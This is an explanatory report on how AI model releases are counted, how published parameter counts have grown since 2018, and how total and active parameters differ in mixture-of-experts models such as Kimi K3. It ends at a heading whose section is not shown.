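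Some of the established companies' additional releases were extra versions of the same generation. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 as a single flagship model, while GPT-5.6 came in three versions, which scored 59, 55 and 51 on Artificial Analysis's index. By 23 November 2026, Google had announced four versions of Gemini 4 (Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon and Neon). DemandSphere's tracker lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 separately, although DemandSphere says they are the same model with two levels of safeguards.

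The effect on a count can be estimated from DemandSphere's log. Between 1 September and 7 October 2026 it has 21 new models. Counting each developer's same-day releases once leaves 17 launches, so simultaneous versions added about a quarter to the total. This understates the role of versions, because developers also spread them out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and its cheaper siblings, Sol and Luna, on 22 September, which makes two launches even under Segreto's strict rule. (A cheaper version can also be a separately trained model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion total parameters and its Flash sibling 309 billion, so the two can't be one set of parameters at different prices.)

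Developers also update the same base model more often. Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash, and it was the fourth Flash release in under four months. Willison noted that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 is the same size as GLM-5 and shares its paper, which suggests more post-training on the same base. Segreto thinks part of the recent acceleration came from companies no longer saving every improvement for an annual flagship. If so, that part can't continue indefinitely, because each company can make the change only once.

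Version numbers don't reliably show which releases are updates. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash belongs to a new family with a different architecture, though its name suggests a small revision of V4 Flash. xAI likewise used a new and larger base model for Grok 4.7. A rule that excludes every release with a decimal point in its version number would miss both.

New training runs are the hardest part of the growth to measure, because many developers don't say whether a release has a new base. Of the 21 models in DemandSphere's log, about five appear from their descriptions to have one: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7, Mistral Large 4, Reflection AI's Beam and Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1. Gemini 3.8 Flash is explicitly an update. Most of the other descriptions are too unclear to tell, so the true number could be considerably higher.

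The longer record suggests that training runs have increased much more slowly than releases. Epoch AI, which counts distinct runs, finds that the number of notable models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute has grown by about 11% a year since 2010, though it considers even that trend weak. If the ten developers on Keenable's list had increased their training runs by 18% a year, the faster of Epoch's two overall rates, they would have carried out 39% more runs in 2025 than in 2023. Their releases increased four-fold over the same period, so releases per run would have nearly tripled.

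That calculation is rough because Epoch's rate covers universities and small companies as well as the largest developers, and the ten on Keenable's list may have expanded their training much faster than the rest. DeepSeek, for example, released its first model in late 2023, so nearly all of its training runs came after the starting year.

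## How published parameter counts have changed since 2018

A model's size normally changes only when its developer trains a new base model, so sizes change much less often than model names. The largest published parameter count grew more than ten-thousandfold between 2018 and 2021. By the end of 2024, the best open-weight models were smaller than GPT-3 was in 2020. The largest published counts have since grown quickly again, though developers still release many small models.

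### Growth from 2018 to 2021

GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in June 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. This was about a 1,500-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every two months. In January 2021, Google researchers introduced the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts research model with about 1.6 trillion total parameters.

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) places these jumps in a longer record of 238 notable machine-learning models, 71 of them language models. Until 2018, model size doubled about every 39 months. From 2018 to 2022, a single trend line through all the models gives a doubling every four months, or roughly eightfold growth a year.

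The eightfold figure summarizes those years poorly, because a model's date explains less than a third of the variation in size. Villalobos and colleagues instead split the models into two groups. The 102 models below 20 billion parameters roughly tripled in size each year, while the 27 models above 70 billion showed no trend. The language models in this upper group appeared to shrink over time only when the data included the Switch Transformer and GShard, two early mixture-of-experts models. The largest models therefore made one large jump in size around 2020 and then stopped growing. Extending the eightfold trend from GPT-3 would have predicted a model of 11 trillion parameters by mid-2022.

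### The gap between 20 and 70 billion

Almost no models fell between the two groups, in a range that Villalobos and colleagues called the parameter gap. To test whether the gap could have arisen by chance, they generated 10,000 artificial sets of 238 models, assuming that sizes follow a steady exponential trend with random scatter. In each set, they measured the widest empty stretch with at least ten models on each side. By this test, a gap as wide as the real one had a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

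For language models alone, the probability was 1 in 50. This is the fairer test, since the gap was mostly in language models. But the figure is a little too low, because people had noticed the gap before anyone tested it. The dataset also left out some models that would have partly filled the gap. It included only the largest model from each paper, which excluded a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model didn't meet the criteria for notability.

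Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations, without much confidence in either:

- A single server with 8 or 16 chips could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Anything larger had to be split across servers, which took a lot of engineering, and that fixed cost made more sense for a model well above the threshold than for one just over it. But the practitioners they wrote to didn't mention this as a major factor.
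- GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so a team that wanted to beat it had to build something of similar size, and a team that didn't had little reason to go beyond 20 billion.

They expected the gap to close within a couple of years, and it did. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a curated reference of model sizes and dates, has 93 entries dated between January and 23 November 2026. Of these, 21 have between 20 and 70 billion total parameters, but all except one of the 21 are between 25 and 40 billion. Only two models in the whole list fall between 40 and 100 billion. Sizes still cluster, partly for practical reasons. Lambert and Brand note that 32 and 70 billion became standard sizes because they suited popular hardware.

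### The contraction up to December 2024

Erdil found that the best open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's quality index on 13 December 2024 were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both were dense and smaller than GPT-3 but performed better than the original GPT-4. Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that the leading closed models had shrunk too, mainly because smaller models are cheaper to run.

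This contraction was in the size of the highest-scoring open-weight model, which in 2024 was smaller than GPT-3. The largest open-weight model grew during the same year. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of flagship open-weight models, includes two large mixture-of-experts models from March 2024, Databricks' DBRX with 132 billion total parameters and xAI's Grok-1 with 314 billion. Meta released the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that July.

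Erdil didn't expect the shrinkage to last, and gave around an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. DeepSeek uploaded V3 less than two weeks later.

### Renewed growth since DeepSeek V3

| Date | Open-weight model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Grok-1 | 314 billion | 79 billion |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 405 billion (dense) |
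| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, claims in its announcement *Kimi K3* (2026) that its models set the upper limit on open-model size for nine of the previous twelve months. That fits the dates in the table, where Kimi K2 led from July 2025 until DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook it in late April. Tunguz (2026) dates K3 to 16 July and Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) to 17 July, while Raschka uses 27 July, Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

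Raschka's list up to 23 November 2026 includes no open-weight model larger than K3. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3 and has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its Hugging Face page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). In October, 刘 (2026), *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, rounded this up to the 3-trillion class and reported that the new model remained the world's largest open model. Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion for the model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4 is slightly higher than K3's size, but his statement is the only evidence for it.

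The second-largest open-weight model of the year is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones, according to NVIDIA. Raschka's gallery omits it, so even a careful list can be incomplete.

Alibaba's published sizes also show how a change in release policy can look like growth. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that its largest open-weight model went from 235 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family to 397 billion with Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Tunguz dates the preview of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model to 19 July, so the open-weight series grew six-fold in about five months. But Alibaba already had a closed 1-trillion-parameter model, Qwen3-Max, and the increase from that model is only 2.4-fold.

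Other developers have also increased their parameter counts, usually in steps. Z.ai more than doubled its flagship GLM model from 355 billion parameters in December 2025 to 744 billion in February 2026, but GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, still has about 750 billion. Mistral released a 1-trillion-parameter model in October. NVIDIA reportedly plans to increase from 550 billion to more than a trillion with Nemotron 4, though that would still be smaller than the leading Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model*.

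### How fast the largest model is growing

A doubling time follows from any two sizes and the time between them:

doubling time = months elapsed / log₂(later size / earlier size)

Kimi K3 came out 19 months after DeepSeek V3 and has 4.2 times as many total parameters. That is equivalent to doubling about every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year.

This rate is based on four models from two companies, and the measurement period ends in the month a new record was set, which makes growth look faster. That record had not been broken by 23 November, 23 months after DeepSeek V3. Measuring to that date gives a doubling time of about 11 months.

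Active parameters grew more slowly, from 37 to 104 billion, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the increase came in one step, from DeepSeek V4 Pro's 49 billion to K3's 104 billion. K3 has 16 times GPT-3's total parameters but uses fewer per token than GPT-3 did in 2020.

The consultancy Omdia published a very different growth rate two months before K3 came out. In Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), parameter growth in frontier models has been only around 5% a year since 2021, after an increase of more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Omdia's announcement doesn't list the models behind the figure, but it is easy to get something close to it by choosing the right starting point:

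| From | To | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | GPT-3 (May 2020) | 1,500-fold | about 40-fold |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 3.8-fold | 34% |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 16-fold | 57% |
| Switch Transformer (January 2021) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | none | 0% |
| Switch Transformer (January 2021) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.75-fold | 11% |
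| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.2-fold | 146% |

The measured growth in parameter counts depends on where the series starts. If it starts with the giant mixture-of-experts models of 2021, the next five years look flat, because DeepSeek did not release a model as large as the Switch Transformer until April 2026. Starting with GPT-3, a dense model only eight months older than the Switch Transformer, gives growth of 57% a year up to K3. Starting at the end of 2024, when the best open-weight models were small, gives the fastest recent rate.

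Each rate is correct for its pair of models, but they suit different purposes. The 0% and 11% rates compare the Switch Transformer, a research experiment, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which are general-purpose models that people use. These rates therefore describe growth in the largest published network rather than in the size of working models. The rate since DeepSeek V3 compares similar models, since all four are mixture-of-experts flagships, but it covers less than two years. The GPT-3 series covers a longer period, which helps with a long-range forecast, but it begins with a dense model and ends with one that uses under 4% of its parameters per token.

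### Typical sizes and the small end

Most models are far smaller than the largest one. The 93 models in Raschka's list for 2026 range from Liquid AI's 350-million-parameter model to Kimi K3, which is 8,000 times as large. Their median size is 124 billion parameters, and a few very large models raise the mean to about 395 billion. Thirteen models have at least a trillion parameters, but they share only seven underlying networks. Three of the 13 use K3's network: the original, K3.1 Pro and a version that the company Fireworks post-trained to reason more briefly.

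Developers have kept releasing small models throughout the year. Of the 39 listed models with under 50 billion parameters, 20 date from January to June and 19 from July to November. In February, the same month as GLM-5, Cohere released Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, and another developer released Nanbeige 4.1, a 3-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Large dense models have nearly disappeared from the list. The largest dense model listed has 33 billion parameters, whereas the two best open-weight models of December 2024 were dense models with 70 and 123 billion.

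Raschka picks models with interesting designs, so his median is much higher than the median of all uploaded models. TechInsights' *Global AI Model Trends 2025* (2025) analysed models of all kinds on Hugging Face and found that 52% had fewer than 1 billion parameters and nearly 70% had fewer than 3 billion. Only 0.04% had more than 256 billion, which would be at most a few hundred of the roughly two million models then on the site.

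Downloads show which of these sizes people choose. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) uses Hugging Face's complete weekly download history and measures or estimates the size of nearly every model in its sample of 851,000. The mean size of a downloaded model rose 25-fold, from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

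A single model could account for most of that rise in the mean. DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, made up 2.8% of downloads of recently created models in the year to August 2025, so it would contribute roughly 19 billion parameters to the mean. This is only a rough check, because the download share and the mean cover somewhat different sets of downloads. Longpre and colleagues interpret the gap between the mean and median as a split between a few users with a lot of computing power and a majority whose resources have grown only modestly. They also found that the mean size of newly created models was higher than that of downloaded ones and rising faster, which suggests that developers are scaling up before most users can run the results.

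The median for all kinds of model is low partly because it covers models for classifying text, recognising images and other tasks that need few parameters. Lambert and Brand, who track only prominent language models, find that models with under 10 billion parameters make up about 75% of downloads and those with 7 to 9 billion make up 34%. About 41% of downloads are therefore of models with under 7 billion, so the median download is in the 7-to-9-billion range, roughly twenty times the median for all models.

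The right statistic depends on the question:

| Question | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most that an open-weight model demands of hardware? | Largest total size | 2.8 trillion (November 2026) |
| How large is a new open model that a specialist thinks worth describing? | Median in Raschka's list | 124 billion (2026) |
| What size of language model do people usually download? | Median download in Lambert and Brand's data | 7–9 billion (April 2026) |
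| How large is the usual download of any kind of model? | Median in Longpre and colleagues' data | 406 million (2025) |
| How large is the usual upload? | Median implied by TechInsights' shares | under 1 billion (September 2025) |

The first of these matters to anyone planning data centres, because Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 accelerator chips. It gives almost no information about what an ordinary user runs at home.

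None of these medians shows which models are used most, because one download can lead to a single test or to millions of requests. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, divides open models into small (under 15 billion parameters), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large. Small models' share of usage fell even as new ones were released, while medium and large models gained share. OpenRouter's traffic is skewed toward larger models, unlike download counts, because people who run a small model on their own computer don't need a paid service. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because its users and selection of models are too limited.

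## Mixture-of-experts models and their small active parameter counts

Every open-weight record-holder since DeepSeek V3 has been a mixture-of-experts model, so a chart of model sizes can show either total or active parameters, and the two can move in opposite directions. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen line, whose total parameters rose from 235 to 397 billion between two generations while its active parameters fell from 22 to 17 billion.

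### How a token passes through the experts

Each layer of a language model consists mainly of attention followed by a feed-forward block, which transforms each token separately. The feed-forward blocks hold a large share of the parameters. Mixture-of-experts models replace these blocks with sets of experts and usually leave attention unchanged.

For every token, the layer then goes through four steps:

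1. A router, itself a small set of parameters, computes a score for each expert from the list of numbers that represents the token.
2. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. Each chosen expert processes the token.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by a weight from the router and adds up the results.

Raschka writes this as

output(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

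where x is the token's representation, Eᵢ is expert i and gᵢ is its router weight. If a layer chooses two experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its output is 70% of the first expert's result plus 30% of the second's. DeepSeek V3 chooses eight out of 256. Each layer with experts makes its own choice, and two tokens in the same sentence can go to different experts.

*Mixture of Experts*, by leerob, reports that when Mistral traced the routing inside its Mixtral model, it found that the experts divided the work by syntax. The model routed texts on mathematics, biology and philosophy in almost the same way. Training doesn't produce one sub-network for mathematics and another for French, although the word "expert" suggests that it does.

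Many models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. DeepSeek V3 has one in each layer that uses experts, and K3 has two. Raschka thinks they help because a shared expert can learn common patterns once, leaving the other experts more room to specialise. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that models with shared experts clearly beat models without them, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Ant Group, found that shared experts had only a secondary effect on efficiency.

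Routers also need some pressure to spread tokens evenly. Without it, a few experts can attract most of the tokens, get most of the training and attract still more, and the chips that hold them become a bottleneck. The usual remedy is an extra penalty during training for uneven assignment. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, used such a penalty, but they note that it can interfere with learning, and that with only a few experts this can outweigh the benefit of having them. Moonshot AI instead sets K3's expert allocation directly from the distribution of router scores, a method it calls Quantile Balancing. It says that at K3's level of sparsity, routing becomes a "first-order" problem. (A sparser model is one that uses a smaller share of its experts or parameters per token.)

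### What each count costs

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* expresses the two counts with the same three ingredients:

total = always-active part + N × one expert

active = always-active part + K × one expert

N is the number of routed experts per layer, K is the number chosen, and "one expert" means one expert's parameters summed over all layers. The always-active part is the attention, embeddings, routers, shared experts and output layer. The activation ratio is the number of active parameters divided by the total number of parameters.

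The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, because any expert might be needed for the next token and so all of them have to be in memory. K3's routed experts take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, more than twice the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

A model's active parameter count determines how much arithmetic it does per token. At two operations per active parameter, K3 needs about 208 billion operations to process a token, while the dense Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 billion. K3 stores seven times as many parameters as Llama but does about a quarter of the arithmetic per token. Adding experts barely changes the arithmetic, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) points out, but every added expert takes up memory.

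This division is too simple for a busy server, which processes many tokens together in a batch. If a batch has 560 tokens and each goes to 16 of K3's 896 routed experts in a layer, the average expert gets only ten tokens. The server still has to read nearly all the experts from memory, and each read serves ten tokens instead of the 560 it would serve in a dense model. *The qs Inequality* (2026) describes a second penalty. The stored experts take up memory that could hold more users' conversations, so the batch has to be smaller.

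Epoch AI warns against estimating serving costs from active parameters alone. By its rough calculation, a model that uses an eighth of its parameters costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size when the server has to answer quickly and the context is short. Active parameters are a better guide when the server can work slowly or is reading a long prompt, because arithmetic is then the main constraint.

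### Why Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters

When Moonshot announced K3, it withheld the active count. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from before the weights came out, gives "an estimated 50 billion". The article doesn't explain the estimate, but it matches a simple calculation from the published figures:

2.8 trillion × 16 / 896 = 50 billion

The model card that Moonshot AI later released lists 104 billion active parameters, more than twice the calculated number. The calculation is too low because it applies the ratio of active experts to the whole model, as if only one in 56 of the attention parameters were active too.

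The published dimensions make it possible to count the parts separately. K3 has 93 layers, and all but one use experts. A routed expert consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters. Sixteen of them in each of 92 layers make 48.6 billion. The other parts follow in the same way from the configuration file that Moonshot AI published with the model:

| Part of Kimi K3 | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
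|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,723 | 48.6 |
| Attention | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Shared experts | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Projections into and out of the routed experts | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Output table, routers and the one dense feed-forward block | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 2,778 | 104.2 |

The early estimate was therefore close for the routed experts, but it left out 56 billion parameters that run on every token. These are only 2% of K3's total parameters but more than half of those it uses for each token. Tim Rots, a programmer who rebuilt Moonshot AI's design from its technical report, counted 104.1 billion active parameters and 2.778 trillion in total.

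Adding the two shared experts to the simple calculation barely changes the estimate. Using 18 of 898 experts would give 56 billion active parameters, which is still too low, partly because the shared experts are twice as large as the routed ones. K3 compresses each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the routed experts process it, while the shared experts work at full width. *LatentMoE* (2026), which describes this technique and tests it on models of up to 95 billion parameters, explains that halving the width halves the computation each expert needs, so a designer can double both the number of experts and the number chosen without increasing the computation needed to run the model.

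The sum in the table matches Moonshot's active count only if it excludes the input embeddings, which have another 1.2 billion parameters. The model looks up one row of the embedding matrix per token instead of multiplying by all of it, so leaving it out is reasonable, but other developers may include it. Raschka notes that the convention "is not perfectly standardized" and advises checking whether an active count includes embeddings, shared experts and the output layer. Mistral Large 3 has 39 billion active parameters as a language model and 41 billion with its image encoder, according to the notes in eliebak's *MoE Model Sparsity*, an interactive chart of these models. Some of LongCat Flash's experts do nothing, so the number of parameters it uses varies from token to token.

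### Activation ratios since 2024

Developers report both counts for a few large models in *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's material on K3, the South Korean *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). The table's other figures come from third-party lists. Digital Applied (2026) gives the ratio for Mixtral 8x22B, and Raschka gives the figures for Ling 2.5 and Tencent's model.

| Date | Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Activation ratio |
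|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | 140 | 39 | 28% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 9.4% |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 32 | 3.1% |
| January 2026 | A.X K1 | 519 | 33 | 6.4% |
| January 2026 | Trinity Large | 400 | 13 | 3.3% |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 17 | 4.3% |
| February 2026 | Ling 2.5 1T | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% |
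| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2,780 | 104 | 3.7% |
| August 2026 | Tencent Hy4-preview | 770 | 49 | 6.4% |
| November 2026 | K2-Horizon | 375 | 23 | 6.1% |

The ratio of active to total parameters fell by a factor of nine in the fifteen months between Mixtral 8x22B and Kimi K2. In the next sixteen months, no model in the table went below K2's 3.1%. Baidu's ERNIE 5 may be slightly sparser, since eliebak's notes list under 3% of its 2.4 trillion parameters as active, but its weights are closed. Many 2026 models activate 6% or more of their parameters, although over 40 models rank as sparser than Ling 2.5 in Raschka's list.

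So the decline in the activation ratio has levelled off, at least for now. The choice of experts, however, has continued to get sparser in models for which both numbers are available. The two formulas above make it possible to separate these trends, because they can be solved for the always-active part. With r for the share of routed experts chosen,

always-active part = (active − r × total) / (1 − r)

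| | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts chosen | 8 of 256 | 8 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Share of routed experts chosen | 3.1% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Always-active part (billions) | about 17 | about 11 | about 56 |
| Activation ratio | 5.5% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

K3 uses a smaller share of its experts for each token than K2 does, but its activation ratio is higher because its always-active part is about five times as large. Most of that part is attention. K3 has 93 layers to K2's 61, and 96 attention heads (parallel units that compare tokens) to K2's 64.

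The always-active part also limits how low the ratio can go. Even if K3 activated no routed experts, it would still use 2% of its parameters per token. A designer can lower the ratio further by adding experts or shrinking attention, but activating fewer of the existing experts soon stops making much difference.

Extrapolating the activation ratio would be a poor way to forecast active parameter counts, because the ratio has moved in both directions. The active count grew more slowly than the total between DeepSeek V3 and V4 Pro (1.3-fold against 2.4-fold), but faster than the total between Kimi K2 and K3 (3.3-fold against 2.7-fold).

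### Experiments on how sparse a model should be

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, tested whether it is best to add experts without limit, given that extra experts add almost no arithmetic. They trained models of different sizes and sparsities at several fixed compute budgets, defining sparsity as the share of experts that a token skips. They then fitted a surface that predicts loss from total size and sparsity.

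Abnar and colleagues found that, with no limit on total size, sparser models had lower loss at every compute budget they tried. As sparsity increased, the best total size rose and the best active size fell. A sparser model uses less compute per token, so it can train on more text with the same budget. They then fitted a formula for loss that includes sparsity as well as size and data. They left out all the models that skipped 98% of their experts and used those to test the formula. K3 skips 98.2%, so it is slightly sparser than any model in these experiments, and it is also far larger.

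*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) repeated the analysis with new training runs and a somewhat different definition of sparsity, and found the same pattern at all five budgets it plots. Before settling on K2's design, Moonshot ran its own version, in which it kept eight chosen experts and one shared expert and varied only the total number. Guo (2025) reproduces Moonshot's chart. According to jianyuh (2025), in *Read on Kimi-K2*, more experts consistently lowered the loss at a fixed amount of compute, and Moonshot used 384, compared with 256 in DeepSeek V3.

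The answer changes when memory is limited. For a fixed total size, Abnar and colleagues found a best level of sparsity, above which the loss rises again. The best level is higher for larger models. It is lower for larger training budgets, because a model that is small for its budget has little to gain from seeing even more text and more to lose from doing less work on each token. (Their closing summary has the effect of the budget the other way round, but the analysis in the body of the paper supports this reading.)

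Ludziejewski and colleagues studied memory limits directly. They trained more than 280 models, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts loss from active parameters, training tokens and the number of experts. In their models the router sends each token to a single expert, so a model with 32 experts uses one thirty-second of them. The formula gives the following best numbers of experts for three common amounts of memory, where 1 means a dense model:

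| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB (home graphics card) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Each column shows the same budget effect that Abnar and colleagues found at a fixed size. A developer who plans to train heavily for a single chip should choose a dense model, which fits with dense designs surviving among the smaller models of 2026. However, the lower rows are extrapolations from much smaller training runs, and the models behind them use older, coarser experts than K3 does.

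Memory limits don't always favour dense models. Ludziejewski and colleagues compared a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters with models of the same total size that had two or four experts, all trained with the same compute. The models with experts used 36% and 61% fewer operations per token, so they could train on more text and reached a lower loss. As a rule of thumb, a model with E experts, where E is at most eight, beats a dense model of the same total size that has had the ideal amount of training for its size, if the model with experts trains on E times as many tokens.

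Tian and colleagues measured the benefit of mixture-of-experts models as "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. Leverage rose steadily as the share of active experts fell, and it also rose with the training budget. It was highest with experts of intermediate size.

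From these results they predicted that a model using 3.1% of its experts would be more than seven times as efficient as a dense one at 10^22 FLOP. To check, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Ling-mini-beta ended with a lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, so the prediction held. This test is stronger evidence than a fit to past runs, although both models are very small by current standards.

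Lower loss may not help equally on every task. Abnar and colleagues compared models with equal loss and found that sparsity made no difference to scores on language understanding, common sense or world knowledge, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. The researchers suspect that reading comprehension depends more on computation per token. In a further test, writing out the reasoning step by step helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar active parameter count. Reasoning models do this routinely, so the weakness may matter less now than in those experiments.

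In all these loss curves, more sparsity is better when total size is unconstrained, so they don't explain why activation ratios stopped falling. Practical limits are the more likely cause. Abnar and colleagues did not account for memory or communication between chips. The developers of A.X K1 chose 519 billion total and 33 billion active parameters to store as much knowledge as their hardware allowed while keeping responses fast enough.

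### Does a mixture-of-experts model match a dense one of size √(total × active)?

People who run open models on their own computers often use a rule of thumb to compare the two designs. The rule equates a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of the two counts:

dense-equivalent size = √(total × active)

By this rule, a model with 200 billion total and 3 billion active parameters would be about as good as a dense model with 24 billion. The equivalent dense size is the active count divided by the square root of the activation ratio, which is 1.9 times the active count for Mixtral 8x22B and 5.7 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

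At today's ratios, this is close to one experimental result. *The qs Inequality* cites evidence that a dense model needs four to six times as many active parameters to match a mixture-of-experts model's loss with equal training compute. The rule gives multiples in that range for activation ratios between 2.8% and 6.3%, which covers most of the recent models in the table above. It does less well in direct comparisons:

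| Mixture-of-experts model | Total / active (billions) | Dense equivalent by the rule | Dense model compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 / 2.8 | 6.7 billion | 7 billion | about equal |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 / 0.85 | 3.9 billion | 6.1 billion | mixture slightly better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 / 3 | 9.5 billion | 32 billion | dense slightly better |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 / 10 | 35 billion | 27 billion | about equal |

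The first two results come from Tian and colleagues. Ling-mini-beta is the cleanest test because both models had the same training data. The rule's estimate in that test was at least a third too low. The Qwen3 comparison comes from Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, who was surprised that the dense model was only slightly better. If the two are that close, the rule is off by a factor of about three. The last comparison comes from a Hacker News commenter, suprjami, and the rule's estimate there is about 30% too high. Both Qwen comparisons involve finished assistants, so differences in post-training could account for much of the result. Another commenter in the same discussion dismissed the rule as years old and no longer relevant.

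The errors go in both directions, so a different constant wouldn't fix them. The rule also leaves out training data. Ludziejewski and colleagues base their formula on the finding that the advantage of experts grows with the number of training tokens, and Tian and colleagues found that leverage depends on the compute budget. Two models with the same total and active counts can therefore have different dense equivalents.

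A model's dense equivalent also depends on the basis of comparison. With equal training data, the dense equivalent of Ling-mini-beta was about seven times its active size. With equal compute, a larger dense model would have to train on less text, so the comparison is different. For factual recall, the equivalent is close to the total parameter count. For fast serving, Epoch AI uses a separate formula that puts the 140-billion-parameter Mixtral 8x22B at around 90 billion, while the square-root rule would give 74 billion.

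The square-root rule has more than one version. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies the discount only to the experts and counts attention and shared parameters in full. For K3, that gives a dense equivalent of about 420 billion parameters, while the usual rule gives 538 billion. Neither figure has been checked against a real dense model, because nobody has published one of that size trained on K3's data.

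In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a small mixture-of-experts model overtook a dense model with the same active computation after about 10,000 training steps. A dense model with the same total of 85 million parameters beat the mixture-of-experts model, but used about 93 times as much computation in its feed-forward blocks. With the same training data, a mixture-of-experts model should therefore usually perform between a dense model of its active size and one of its total size. For K3, those sizes are 104 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters.

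### Which count to put on a chart

Total parameters are the right count for charts about storage, downloads and the hardware needed to hold a model, and the better count for charts about how much models know. Active parameters are the right count for arithmetic per token and training compute. Using total parameters to estimate training compute would put Kimi K2 at almost 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Epoch AI's forecast. A forecaster who made this mistake across the database would find far too many models near that threshold.

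A chart of model size over time is harder to get right because it usually mixes dense and mixture-of-experts models. If it shows only total parameters, the 2024 shift to mixture-of-experts models looks like a jump in scale. Showing only active parameters hides that shift and makes K3 look smaller than GPT-3. It is better to plot both counts for each model and mark the dense models, whose two counts are equal. If a developer gives only the total, as Moonshot did for K3 at first, the active count should stay blank unless the published architecture is detailed enough to calculate it.

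Neither total nor active parameter count is enough to judge a model's capability without the amount of training data. A dense-equivalent size puts every model on one axis, but it makes a guess about efficiency look like a measurement. Based on the Qwen3 comparison, a chart that uses dense-equivalent sizes needs an upward error bar of at least a factor of three for each mixture-of-experts model.

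## How the sizes of undisclosed models are estimated

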